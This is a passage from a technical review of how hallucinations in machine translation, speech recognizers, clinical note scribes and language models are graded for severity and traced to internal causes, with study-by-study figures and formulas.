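A longer version of the clinic sentence is "The clinic moved to Harlow Street in March and opens at eight." One French translation might mean "The school left Baker Street in June and closes at eight." It has the wrong institution, direction, street, month and final verb. If all five errors are major, it scores 5 × 5 = 25. Another translation might mean "The council passed the budget last night." This is a non-translation, so it also scores 25.

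The score puts a thoroughly garbled sentence and an invented one on the same scale and rates them equally bad. This equality comes from the scoring rules, not from a finding about readers. Each major error counted 5 points and translators could mark at most five errors per segment, so even a sentence with eight major errors would score 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. If they had chosen 10, the weight in the MQM standard, and left a non-translation at 25, a sentence with three major errors would have scored 30, which is worse than a non-translation.

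The labels preserve some information that the score loses, since a translator who chooses "non-translation" can't mark anything else in the segment. But the label doesn't isolate fabrication, because it covers both garbled and unrelated text.

Smaller inventions fall under "addition", and translators graded additions as major less often than mistranslations or omissions. The table gives the share of each category that they graded as major.

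| Category | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Omission | 13.4% | 61.3% |
| Mistranslation | 27.2% | 71.5% |

These shares are strong evidence against the claim that inventions are the worst errors, though they probably understate how bad machine inventions are. They include translations by humans, who often add words on purpose and lost more points for additions than the machines did. The first row also leaves out fully detached sentences, which count as non-translations. But even if every non-translation were an invention, the share of inventions rated major in the German translations would rise from 6.7% to about 16%, still well below the figure for mistranslations.

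### How translation evaluations grade severity now

The best-known evaluations are those of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. In 2025, annotators marked error spans as major or minor. They used Error Span Annotation, which also scores each segment from 0 to 100, for most languages and MQM for two language pairs (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For MQM scores, WMT (2025) kept the weights of 1 for minor errors and 5 for major ones, and counted critical errors as major.

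WMT's guidelines for human annotators also include a four-point scale, which *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes. An error at point 1 slightly changes the wording without affecting clarity or intent, and at point 2 the message stays mostly clear. At point 3 the distortion misleads the reader, and at point 4 it leaves the translation unfaithful. Points 1 and 2 count as minor, and points 3 and 4 as major. Another scheme, RATE, has five levels. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) converts it to MQM by discarding the lowest level, for "negligible or arguable" errors, and splitting the other four evenly between minor and major.

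None of these grades depends on where the wrong content came from. The Dutch translation mentioned earlier named North Korea where the English had only "its". An annotator might give that addition a 1 if the author meant North Korea, and a 3 or 4 if the author meant Iran.

People also disagree about major errors, though less than about minor ones. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared separate rounds of human annotation using F1, which measures how well two sets of marks match on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones.

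A high severity grade doesn't always mean harm, either. *SINITICMTERROR* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2025) includes a Mandarin translation of "The weather is beautiful today" that inserts "I think" and uses a word for "beautiful" that suits people better than weather. It grades the mistranslation as minor and the insertion as major, even though adding "I think" to a remark about the weather is unlikely to harm anyone.

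### Sorting errors by harm

For a 2021 WMT task, translators looked directly for harmful errors. Their guidelines, the same ones that excuse "john smith", list five categories of critical error: toxic language, risks to health or safety, wrong names, reversed sentiment or negation, and wrong numbers, dates, times or units. Such errors can arise through mistranslation, hallucination or deletion.

A "critical" label doesn't show whether translation software invented anything. A translation of "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" is dangerous if it tells people to shake hands, or if it drops the first half and says only that they will catch the virus. In the guidelines' example of a critical hallucination, the translation adds "Not enough sex?" to the question "What is the problem?" The guidelines also say to ignore small additions, omissions and mistranslations that don't affect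 a reader's understanding.

The examples show that every route can lead to harm, but not how often each one does. Harm is also not always easier to classify than fabrication. Al Sharou and Specia added categories for wrong instructions and other critical changes of meaning, and had three translators per language check 100 sentences in Chinese, Italian and Arabic. The translators' average agreement (kappa) was 0.71 to 0.83 on whether a sentence contained a critical error, but only 0.42 to 0.62 on the error's category. Some translators marked breaches of grammar or style as critical, despite instructions to flag only errors with catastrophic consequences.

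### Severity of invented speech

For HALAS, Barański and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade the severity of the hallucinations that people had marked. A minor hallucination has little impact, a moderate one partly obstructs the message or shifts its context, and a severe one contradicts or alters the meaning. The model graded each case five times, and they kept the most frequent grade.

All seven recognizers produced fewer moderate fabrications than minor or severe ones. For Parakeet, CrisperWhisper and Whisper large v3, most fabrications were minor, but more than a quarter were severe. For Whisper large v2 and the two Canary models, over 38% were severe. The large share of minor cases is evidence against treating fabrications as simply the worst errors. Many of these minor cases were presumably stock phrases, since each recognizer's ten most frequent fabrications made up 55% of its total on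 average.

These grades deserve caution because GPT-4o mini assigned them, not a person. Barański and colleagues report a kappa above 0.79, but it measures agreement between repeated runs of the model, which could make the same mistake every time. The model also did badly at finding the hallucinations in HALAS, which is a reason to doubt its judgment of their severity. The shortage of moderate cases might partly reflect how the model understood the three labels.

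*Careless Whisper* is an older study in which people did the grading. Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings from interviews with people with and without aphasia through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They expected invented text to change between runs, so they used software to pick out recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the speaker had said. They then checked these by hand.

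In one recording the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's April and May transcripts both begin "Take the bread and add butter", but the April one continues with softened butter in a mixing bowl and the May one with an egg wash. The manual check confirmed inventions in 187 recordings, or 1.4% (the paper's summary says "roughly 1%"). Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the others (1.2%), and a similar gap remained after the researchers matched the groups on age, gender, education and other traits. This comparison doesn't measure how harmful the invented text was.

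The two runs produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of these harmful. They sorted the harms into three groups, which overlap slightly:

- **Violence (19%):** references to violence or death, sexual innuendo and stereotypes.
- **False associations (13%):** made-up names, places, relationships and health conditions.
- **False authority (8%):** phrases typical of YouTubers or newscasters, thanks to viewers, and website addresses, which criminals could use for phishing.

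"Thank you for watching!" belongs to the last group. A reader could dismiss it or a bare "thank you" at a glance, so it would be odd to call only the first harmful. The 38% therefore depends on a broad idea of harm. It also leaves out the shortest inventions, because the software looked for differences of several words. The most frequent inventions in HALAS are only one or two words long, so including the shortest ones would probably lower the harmful share.

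The reported hallucination rate is out of date. By December 2023, after an update that made it skip silences, Whisper still hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 recordings.

### Inventions and other errors in clinical notes

Neither speech study graded the severity of ordinary errors, so neither can show whether inventions are worse. Studies of clinical notes allow a better comparison, because doctors rate several kinds of error on the same scale.

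In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare 450 notes written by a language model with transcripts of the consultations. Two clinicians checked every sentence, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and 84 of those were major. The notes also left out 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, and 286 of these omissions were major.

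In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) gave recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes. They separated hallucinations, which have no basis in the recording, from factual inaccuracies, which contradict it. Writing "no chest pain" when nobody discussed chest pain is a hallucination, while writing that symptoms had lasted a week instead of a year is an inaccuracy. Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and the researchers averaged their ratings.

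Taylor and colleagues had doctors rate 356 notes from their own consultations. Their "accidental inclusion" category covers real information from the visit that the scribe wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person, so it is closer to ordinary error than to invention. The table shows the share of each kind of error that doctors rated serious.

| Study | Rated serious if | Hallucinations | Inaccuracies or accidental inclusions | Omissions |
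|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Major | 44% | Not separate | 17% |
| Draper and colleagues | 4 or higher out of 5 | 18.8% | 17.6% | 5.3% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 4 or 5 out of 5 | 22% | 15% | 11% |

In all three studies, a hallucination was more likely to be serious than an omission. But omissions were so common that in two of the studies they accounted for more of the serious errors than hallucinations did. They made up 60% of the serious errors that Draper and colleagues found, and in the notes that Asgari and colleagues checked, major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

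Comparing hallucinations with inaccuracies and accidental inclusions is more relevant to the line between fabrication and ordinary error, and there the difference in severity is small, as are the samples. The percentages from Draper and colleagues fit 3 serious cases out of 16 hallucinations and 3 out of 17 inaccuracies, so one more serious case would move either figure by about six points. Taylor and colleagues counted 9 serious hallucinations out of 41 and 5 serious inclusions out of 33, a difference that chance could easily produce. On this evidence, a false statement in a note is more dangerous than an omission, but it seems to matter little whether the software garbled the statement or invented it, since a wrong dose does the same damage either way.

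The 44% from Asgari and colleagues does not measure inventions alone. They classed only 82 of the 191 hallucinations as "fabricated". Another 56 were negations, some of which may have reversed something the patient said, and the rest concerned context or causes. The notes also came from 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, and one failed experiment produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations.

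Draper and colleagues added up the harm done by each scribe in two ways, which weight severe errors differently. In the linear score, an error counts for its rating, w, so one fatal error (rated 5) equals two and a half negligible ones (rated 2). In the exponential score, it counts for eʷ − e, which is 146 for a fatal error and 4.67 for a negligible one, so one fatal error equals about 31 negligible ones. A scribe that makes a few dangerous errors could therefore look better on the linear score, but worse on the exponential score, than one that makes many errors, most of them harmless.

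### Plausible to whom?

*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from FDA staff, defines a hallucination as an error whose plausibility exceeds some threshold, regardless of its severity. A hallucination is "impactful" if it makes the device perform worse at its task and "benign" if it has no significant effect. Errors below the threshold are obvious ones that users can trace to a known weakness of the device, and these can also be impactful or benign.

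Granstedt and colleagues compare two CT scans. One has streaks because the scanner covered too few angles, and a viewer can see at once that something is wrong. The other, which an AI system sharpened, shows two loops of bowel and some plaque-like spots that aren't there. Only a comparison with a complete scan reveals that they are false. The researchers call both errors impactful, but only the second is a hallucination.

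The definition has a sensible purpose. Doctors have learned to look out for streaks, but a plausible error can get past their usual checks. A device that makes fewer serious errors than its predecessor could therefore do more harm if its remaining errors look right.

But plausibility depends on who is looking, and Granstedt and colleagues accept that the threshold probably varies with the observer and the task. For example, Whisper added "Hyperactivated Antibiotics" to a transcript. A doctor would probably realize that there is no such drug and see an obvious error, but a patient might believe it, which would make it a hallucination for that patient.

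The positions reverse when a recognizer writes "neck" where a patient said "knee". The patient knows where it hurts and will spot the mistake, but a doctor who reads the file later has no reason to doubt it. For that doctor, the misheard word is a hallucination and the invented drug is not, whereas a definition based on sound would classify them the other way around. An error can even change category while the text stays the same, if the reader learns more about the patient.

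An error's impact can also change. Granstedt and colleagues warn that a benign hallucination may become impactful if somebody later relies on it. In tests by Draper and colleagues, one scribe recorded a non-smoker as a pipe smoker. That might not affect the treatment of a rash, but it could mislead another doctor investigating a cough years later.

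## Causes inside speech and translation models

The usual explanation of fabrication is that the decoder, the part of the model that writes the output, has stopped relying on its input. When a recognizer turns "Harlow" into "Harrow", the decoder uses the audio but gets the word wrong. When it adds "after the fire", the decoder continues from patterns it learned in training, with little help from the recording. If this is right, ordinary errors and fabrications have different causes, and measurements inside the model should distinguish them.

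Such a measurement has to distinguish fabrications from ordinary errors. Many studies show only that a signal distinguishes fabrications from good output, which is much weaker evidence. Similarly, a thermometer can distinguish people with flu from healthy people, but not from people with other infections.

### The source's share of a translation

The most direct approach estimates how much of each translated word the model owes to the source sentence. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and two colleagues did this with a method called ALTI+. For each token of the translation, it works roughly as follows:

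1. List the tokens that could have influenced the new one, which are the source tokens and the part of the translation already written.
2. Rewrite the output of each layer as a sum of vectors, one for each of those tokens.
3. Measure how much each vector contributes to the sum, and combine the results across layers into a percentage for each token.
4. Add up the percentages that belong to source tokens.

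The score for the whole translation is the average over its T tokens:

source share = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ cₜ(xᵢ)

Here cₜ(xᵢ) is the contribution of source token xᵢ to translation token t. If the source accounts for 80%, 70% and 30% of three tokens, the translation's source share is 60%.

The researchers tested this on the 3,415 German-to-English translations that professional translators had sorted into correct translations, ordinary errors and hallucinations. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors.

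| Detector | What it measures | All hallucinations | Fully detached only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | The source's share of the translation | 0.849 | 0.987 |
| Sequence log-probability | The translation model's confidence | 0.830 | 0.935 |
| LaBSE | Similarity in meaning, according to a separate model | 0.917 | 0.985 |
| COMET-QE | Estimated quality, according to a separate model | 0.702 | 0.661 |

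The detectors had to rank hallucinations against a mixture of correct translations and ordinary errors, so these scores don't directly measure how well they separate hallucinations from ordinary errors. An AUROC against a mixed group is a weighted average of the AUROCs against its parts, and ordinary errors made up about a third of this mixture. Even if every ranking mistake ALTI+ made on fully detached translations involved an ordinary error, its AUROC against ordinary errors alone would be about 0.96. For all hallucinations, the same worst case gives about 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

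The distribution of the scores also supports the hypothesis. Dale and colleagues found that ordinary errors had much the same source shares as correct translations, which makes sense if a decoder uses the source as much when it mistranslates "March" as "mai" as when it correctly writes "mars". Strongly detached translations fell into two groups, one resembling full detachment and the other ordinary errors. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected two internal processes or only the proportion of invented words in each sentence.

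Good detection alone reveals little about causes. LaBSE detected fully detached translations as well as ALTI+ did, without using the translation model's internals.

### Attention that stays in one place

In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) looked instead at cross-attention, the weights that the decoder assigns to the source tokens. They averaged the weights over the whole translation to find each source token's share of attention, then used optimal transport to measure how far those shares were from a normal pattern. Optimal transport treats two distributions as piles of earth and calculates the least work needed to turn one into the other.

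Their first score, Wass-to-Unif, uses perfectly even attention as the reference and charges the same for moving earth between any two tokens. The distance is then

d = ½ Σᵢ |πᵢ − 1/n|

where πᵢ is the share of attention on source token i and n is the number of source tokens. For a source of four tokens, shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 give a distance of 0.1, while shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.6. A high score means that a few tokens received most of the attention, which earlier researchers had noticed in hallucinations.

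The first score's standard, evenly spread attention, is arbitrary, so a second score, Wass-to-Data, compares a translation's attention with that of the same model's good translations of similar length. It averages the distances to the few closest matches, so a translation scores high only if its attention resembles none of them. A combined detector uses the first score for extreme cases and the second for the rest.

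In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) computed versions of both scores for all six decoder layers on the same German-to-English data. Wass-to-Unif had an AUROC of 0.937 for fully detached translations, but only 0.629 for strongly detached and 0.568 for oscillating ones. Wass-to-Data was more even, at 0.801, 0.770 and 0.790 respectively. In correct translations, the source position that received the most attention changed as the decoder generated text, whereas in fully detached ones it was the same at nearly every step.

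The study by Onyshchuk and colleagues doesn't cleanly compare fabrications with ordinary errors. It compared hallucinations with 2,882 translations that they call "confirmed-correct", leaving out 208 with other labeled errors. But the translators had judged only 2,048 translations in the dataset correct, so more than 800 of the 2,882 must contain ordinary errors. On summaries, their method reached a balanced accuracy of about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. They explain that a summarizer can attend to the right words and still misrepresent them.

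### Artificial and natural hallucinations

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues found evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis. They took English sentences that a model translated well into Chinese, then misspelled or capitalized words or inserted a token at the start. They kept the 2,200 cases in which the translation changed almost completely. In one case, the model translated a misspelled sentence about the group Republicans Abroad as a statement about administrators' right to delete comments.

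One study traced each prediction back through the network to measure how much the source and the words already written each contributed. The source's share was slightly higher, by about 0.1, when the model hallucinated. But much of that share came from a small number of source tokens, especially near the beginning of the sentence, and the pattern barely changed from one output word to the next.

Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier on these artificial cases and tested it on natural hallucinations that bilingual annotators had identified. Its AUROC was 0.914 for German to English and 0.965 for English to Chinese. Incomplete, locally unfaithful and incomprehensible translations made up 35% and 48% of the comparison groups, respectively. By the same worst-case calculation, the AUROC against these ordinary errors alone is at least 0.75 for German to English and 0.93 for English to Chinese.

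The classifier raised false alarms most often on incomprehensible translations whose phrases still corresponded to the source. It also missed some translations detached from the source, in which the model had mistranslated a long stretch of rare words. Annotators judged these to be fabrications, but the cause seems to have been closer to misreading the source.

The two teams disagree about whether the source's share falls, but they used different attribution methods and languages, and Xu and colleagues measured it only on artificial hallucinations. The results fit a modified hypothesis that the decoder stops following the source sentence but may still depend heavily on one part of it. A single source token can influence every word of a translation without providing the information needed to choose the next word.

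### Confidence, quality and repair

The simplest signal is the model's confidence. In their earlier comparison of detectors, Guerreiro and colleagues measured it by sequence log-probability, the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gave the tokens it chose. This was the best detector that didn't need a correct translation for comparison, and it performed about as well as COMET, which needs one.

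COMET-QE, which estimates translation quality without a correct translation for comparison, was poor at detecting hallucinations. Most of the translations it flagged were wrong, but few were hallucinations, and it missed nearly all of those fully detached from the source. Dale and colleagues also found that its scores didn't separate hallucinations from less severe errors, while log-probability gave ordinary errors much the same scores as correct translations. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that developers train quality-estimation tools on too few terrible translations, which could explain COMET-QE's poor results even if hallucinations are simply the worst errors.

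Log-probability had detected hallucinations well in other models, but not in those Xu and colleagues tested, where its AUROC was 0.377 for German to English and 0.498 for English to Chinese. The models could assign low probabilities to faithful translations with rare words and high probabilities to hallucinations made of common words.

Later work on language-model translators doesn't confirm it either, although the evidence is thin. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* tested similar confidence measures on two language models that translate speech. The best measure reached a PR-AUC of 0.25 for one model and 0.17 for the other. PR-AUC summarizes how many of a detector's flags are right at different thresholds, and guessing would have scored about 0.05. The paper counted the 5% of translations with the lowest quality scores as hallucinations, so it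 tested how well the measures find bad translations in general.

The same remedy reduced both hallucinations and ordinary translation errors, which is some evidence against separate causes. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations flagged using log-probability, generated ten alternatives to each by randomly disabling parts of the network, and kept the one that scored highest on COMET-QE. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, the number of hallucinations fell by about two-thirds, and most ordinary errors became correct.

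Fully detached translations were the hardest to repair. Only four of the 44 distinct ones exactly copied sentences in the training data, but these translations contained long passages that were common there. This fits the idea that the decoder had fallen back on its training.

### Stock phrases in transcripts

Speech recognizers often invent the same few phrases, which is a clue to the cause. In HALAS, each recognizer's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its invented output on average, though Barański and colleagues report a range from 34% for one of Nvidia's Canary models to 83% for Parakeet. Thirteen phrases, including "you", "okay", "thank you", "the" and "question", appeared in all seven recognizers' lists of invented phrases.

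So much repetition suggests that patterns learned in training overrode the audio. But short, common words are also reasonable guesses for an unclear half-second of an earnings call, where people often say "thank you" and "question", so a recognizer making the best use of bad audio might produce much the same list. A comparison with the words the recognizers wrote when they misheard something would help. If "you" and "the" were just as common there, the list would be weak evidence about fabrication in particular.

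Similarities between speech recognizers don't settle why they invent the phrases they do. Three of OpenAI's Whisper models had very similar distributions of invented phrases, which suggests that their shared training played a role. But Nvidia's Parakeet differed considerably even from Nvidia's other two models, and some overlap would be expected even if any guess would do.

Audio without speech gives better evidence of habits learned in training. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper on 4,421 real recordings in which voice-detection software found no speech. Of the texts that Whisper large-v3 produced, 53.6% exactly matched an entry in a collection of known hallucinations, compared with roughly 18% to 22% for Whisper models on speech from the same source. The collection includes "thank you for watching", a natural way to end an online video. These recordings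 can't show how the habit relates to ordinary errors, though, because they contain no speech to mishear.

### Reading Whisper's decoder

Barański and colleagues also tested whether hallucinations could be detected from Whisper's activations. They recorded the activations in one layer of the decoder as it finished each transcript, and trained a simple classifier on them using the HALAS labels. The classifier matched the annotators' labels with an F1 score of 53.1%, which rose to 56.1% with three layers. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 41%, even though they, unlike the classifiers, had the correct transcript.

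The decoder therefore contains useful information, but its advantage over text is small. A classifier using only measures such as WER reached 55.4%. In the follow-up study, Jasiński and colleagues raised the language-model score to 58.7% by using a newer model, a list of Whisper's known hallucinations and examples from HALAS. Their own detector, which reads the decoder's activations throughout the transcript, reached 62.1%.

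HALAS is a fairly good place to look for separate causes, because its recordings are difficult and many outputs without hallucinations contain ordinary errors. The original version of the one-layer classifier, from *Beyond Transcription* (2025), only had to distinguish good transcripts from severely degraded ones. On HALAS, 46% of the three-layer classifier's flags were false alarms. The results don't show how many of those were ordinary errors, so they can't establish how well the classifier separates hallucinations from ordinary errors.

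Jasiński and colleagues got much worse results from a classifier trained on Whisper's own confidence measures (its average log-probability, a measure of repetition and its estimate of whether anyone was speaking), with an F1 of only 23.6%. They conclude that these values don't distinguish hallucinations from general trouble with the audio. The decoder's activations must therefore contain information beyond low confidence, but that information could still include clues such as the length of the transcript.

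### Attention maps in speech language models

The April 2026 study of speech language models mentioned above also used attention to detect hallucinations in transcripts. When Qwen2-Audio or Voxtral-3B transcribes correctly, some of its attention moves steadily through the recording as it produces the words. In the study's example of a hallucination, that attention collapsed onto the beginning of the recording.

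The researchers measured four properties of the models' attention: how it was divided between the audio and the words already written, how similar the attention to the audio was from one step to the next, how widely it spread over the audio, and how widely it spread over the text. For Voxtral on recordings from the European Parliament, the first measure alone gave a PR-AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.44 for the best confidence measure. For Qwen2-Audio, all four together gave 0.58, against 0.49.

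The labels make these results weaker support for the hypothesis than they appear. The software labeled a transcript a hallucination if its WER plus a score for its change in meaning exceeded 0.7. Whisper's "kiwi" transcript of the sentence about queuing gets five of seven words wrong, so its WER alone is 0.71. It would count as a hallucination, although most of those words are recognizable mishearings. The detector therefore learned to find very bad transcripts, regardless of what caused the errors.

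The detector also worked poorly under new conditions. A version trained on the parliamentary recordings flagged 67% to 79% of Qwen2-Audio's transcripts of telephone calls, depending on the measures used, although only 21% were labeled as hallucinations. Detectors trained on transcription were little better than guessing on speech translation.

### Retraining three attention heads

Changing a model can provide stronger evidence about causes than observing it. If a change removes fabrications but not ordinary errors, the two probably depend on different parts of the model or on different things it has learned.

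In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads most responsible for the text that Whisper large-v3 invents when a recording contains no speech. Each layer of the model's decoder has 20 self-attention heads, which work in parallel and connect each new token to the text already written. They switched off one head at a time and ran the model on 8,732 short recordings of city sounds. Heads 1, 6 and 11 contributed most to the invented text. The researchers then retrained only those three heads, in every decoder layer, on 105 hours of non-speech audio paired with blank transcripts.

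The table shows how often each version produced any text for the city sounds, and its WER on two sets of English audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech.

| Version of Whisper | Text for non-speech | WER, clear speech | WER, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
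| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

The third row is the best evidence that fabrication and ordinary error have separate causes in speech recognition. Fabrication on non-speech fell by more than four-fifths, while errors on speech hardly changed. This result also fits the hypothesis that the three heads process the text already written and not the audio directly.

But Wang and colleagues measured ordinary errors on audiobooks, which are unlikely to trigger fabrication, and fabrication on city sounds, which contain no speech to mistranscribe. The retrained model may have learned to output nothing for traffic noise while still handling mumbled sentences as it did before. Running it on HALAS would be a better test, because the same recordings produce both kinds of error.

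Zolkepli's experiments show that testing on LibriSpeech can also miss damage to speech recognition. After training on a mixture in which 77% of the clips had blank transcripts, Whisper versions that kept their accuracy on LibriSpeech recovered at most 60.2% of a set of short spoken phrases, down from 69.8%. The training had made them less likely to write those phrases even when somebody said them. Zolkepli didn't test Calm-Whisper, so it is unknown whether that model has the same problem.

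Adding synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent, now spoken aloud, largely solved the problem. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%, and for 47.8% of real recordings without speech, down from 99.9%. It also recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398. Fabrications can evidently fall while ordinary errors rise. This is weaker evidence of separate causes than it first appears, because the training data contained separate examples for each.

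The location of the fault is also uncertain. When Zolkepli adapted only Whisper's attention layers, every version trained with the spoken phrases still wrote words for at least 76% of the real recordings without speech. Also adapting the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, brought the figure as low as 24%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports that adjusting the encoder's activations, before the decoder writes anything, also reduces hallucination on non-speech. The three heads in Calm-Whisper may therefore be a convenient place to suppress invented text even if it starts elsewhere.

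## Causes inside language models

When a chatbot answers a question without a recording or source text to work from, researchers look at whether a wrong answer drew on anything the model had stored about the subject. Two research groups have divided wrong answers this way, but they place the boundary differently.

### Wrong answers with and without the fact

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, count every wrong answer as a hallucination and divide hallucinations by whether the model has the right answer stored. They write "HK−" for an error without the knowledge and "HK+" for an error despite it. The labeling has three steps:

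1. Ask each question six times, once taking the most probable tokens and five times sampling at random.
2. If all six answers are wrong, the model lacks the fact, and the error is HK−. If all six are right, the model has it. Set the other questions aside.
3. Ask the questions that the model got right again, with a different prompt. Any wrong answer is now HK+.

Llama 3.1 8B answered 66% of the TriviaQA questions correctly all six times and 31% incorrectly all six times, leaving 3% with mixed results. This split makes the boundary between known and unknown facts look sharper than it is, because Simhi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes probable tokens more probable. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3. At a temperature of 1, five samples would all be right 17% of the time. At 0.5, the right answer's probability rises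 to about 0.84, and all five would be right 43% of the time. Some partly learned facts will therefore count as known.

The prompts in the third step were mostly harmless. Some told the model to be truthful, some imitated a nervous or folksy user, and one told a story, with typing errors, about a student who only needs to pass a test. The models then gave wrong answers to 4% to 6% of the TriviaQA questions whose answers they had known, and to 7% to 14% of those in Natural Questions, another collection. Llama, for instance, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

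These labels depend only on the models' answers, as do those from the rephrasing test by Kim and colleagues. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked the HK+ and HK− labels by intervening inside the models. They took the difference between the average activations of 48 attention heads on correct answers and on wrong ones, then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model answered. This "steering" supplies no new facts, so it should help only if the model already stores the right answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK− errors, depending on the model and prompt.

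The gap appeared in all three models and with all four kinds of prompt, which is fairly good evidence that the two groups differ. But part of it may come from how the groups were chosen. The model answers every HK+ question correctly with another prompt, so other small changes would probably correct the error too. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show how much of the gap comes from this sensitivity to small changes. Steering also failed to correct about four out of five HK+ errors.

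Probes distinguish the groups only moderately well. In earlier experiments with the same labels, a linear probe sorted TriviaQA answers into correct, HK+ and HK−. Its accuracy was about 50% with mild prompts and 60% to 70% when the prompt included wrong answers for the model to imitate, compared with 33% for guessing. When the probe sorted only the two kinds of error, its accuracy was close to 80% at best, compared with 50% for guessing. Even that may overstate the difference between the errors, because the questions a model can't answer are probably about more obscure things, and a probe could detect obscurity instead.

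The two groups call for different remedies, since a better prompt or steering can recover a stored fact but not a missing one. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a confident HK− answer may come from memorized misinformation, such as the misprinted "April", rather than from fabrication.

A model's confidence doesn't show which facts it lacks either. Between 9% and 43% of HK+ errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. The high-certainty errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict, so they are unlikely to be noise. Methods that make a model abstain when its certainty is low worked well on errors in general but poorly on these. Probes did better, especially after the researchers added more high-certainty errors to the training data.

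### Associated and unassociated errors

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) divides errors by how strongly the answer depends on the subject's name. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". That is wrong, but according to the paper's example, Obama studied in Chicago, and the two names often appear together in training text. The paper calls this an "associated hallucination". If a model has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, the error is "unassociated", because nothing stored about her led to the answer.

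The birthplaces are only illustrations. The data consist of 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. For each one, the researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. They then blocked attention to the person's name, so that later positions in the prompt could no longer draw on it, and recorded the probabilities again. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two distributions, P and Q, are:

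JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) is the sum, over all tokens, of P ln(P/M). The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing, and at most ln 2 (about 0.69).

Suppose only three cities are possible. For Obama, the model gives Chicago a probability of 0.8 and Portland and Boston 0.1 each. Blocking his name changes these probabilities to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, a divergence of 0.19. For Johnston, blocking her name changes them from 0.2, 0.45 and 0.35 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, a divergence of only about 0.002, so her name has almost no effect on the answer.

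Cheang and colleagues class an error as an associated hallucination if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 84% of its errors were unassociated.

That share depends heavily on the threshold, which is strict. Many correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, so an error can depend on the person's name as much as those answers do and still be classed as "unassociated". Splitting a continuous measure at a cutoff also produces two groups even if the errors don't form two clusters.

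The groups nevertheless behaved very differently in tests. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers in LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the name's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Popularity of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 |
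| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Checking several sampled answers for consistency gave a similar result, with an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mostly reflect whether it is recalling something rather than whether its answer is true.

They also trained one version of the model to refuse, using 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. It refused 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind, but only 28% of the associated kind. A second version, trained on associated errors instead, refused only 33% of new questions of the associated kind.

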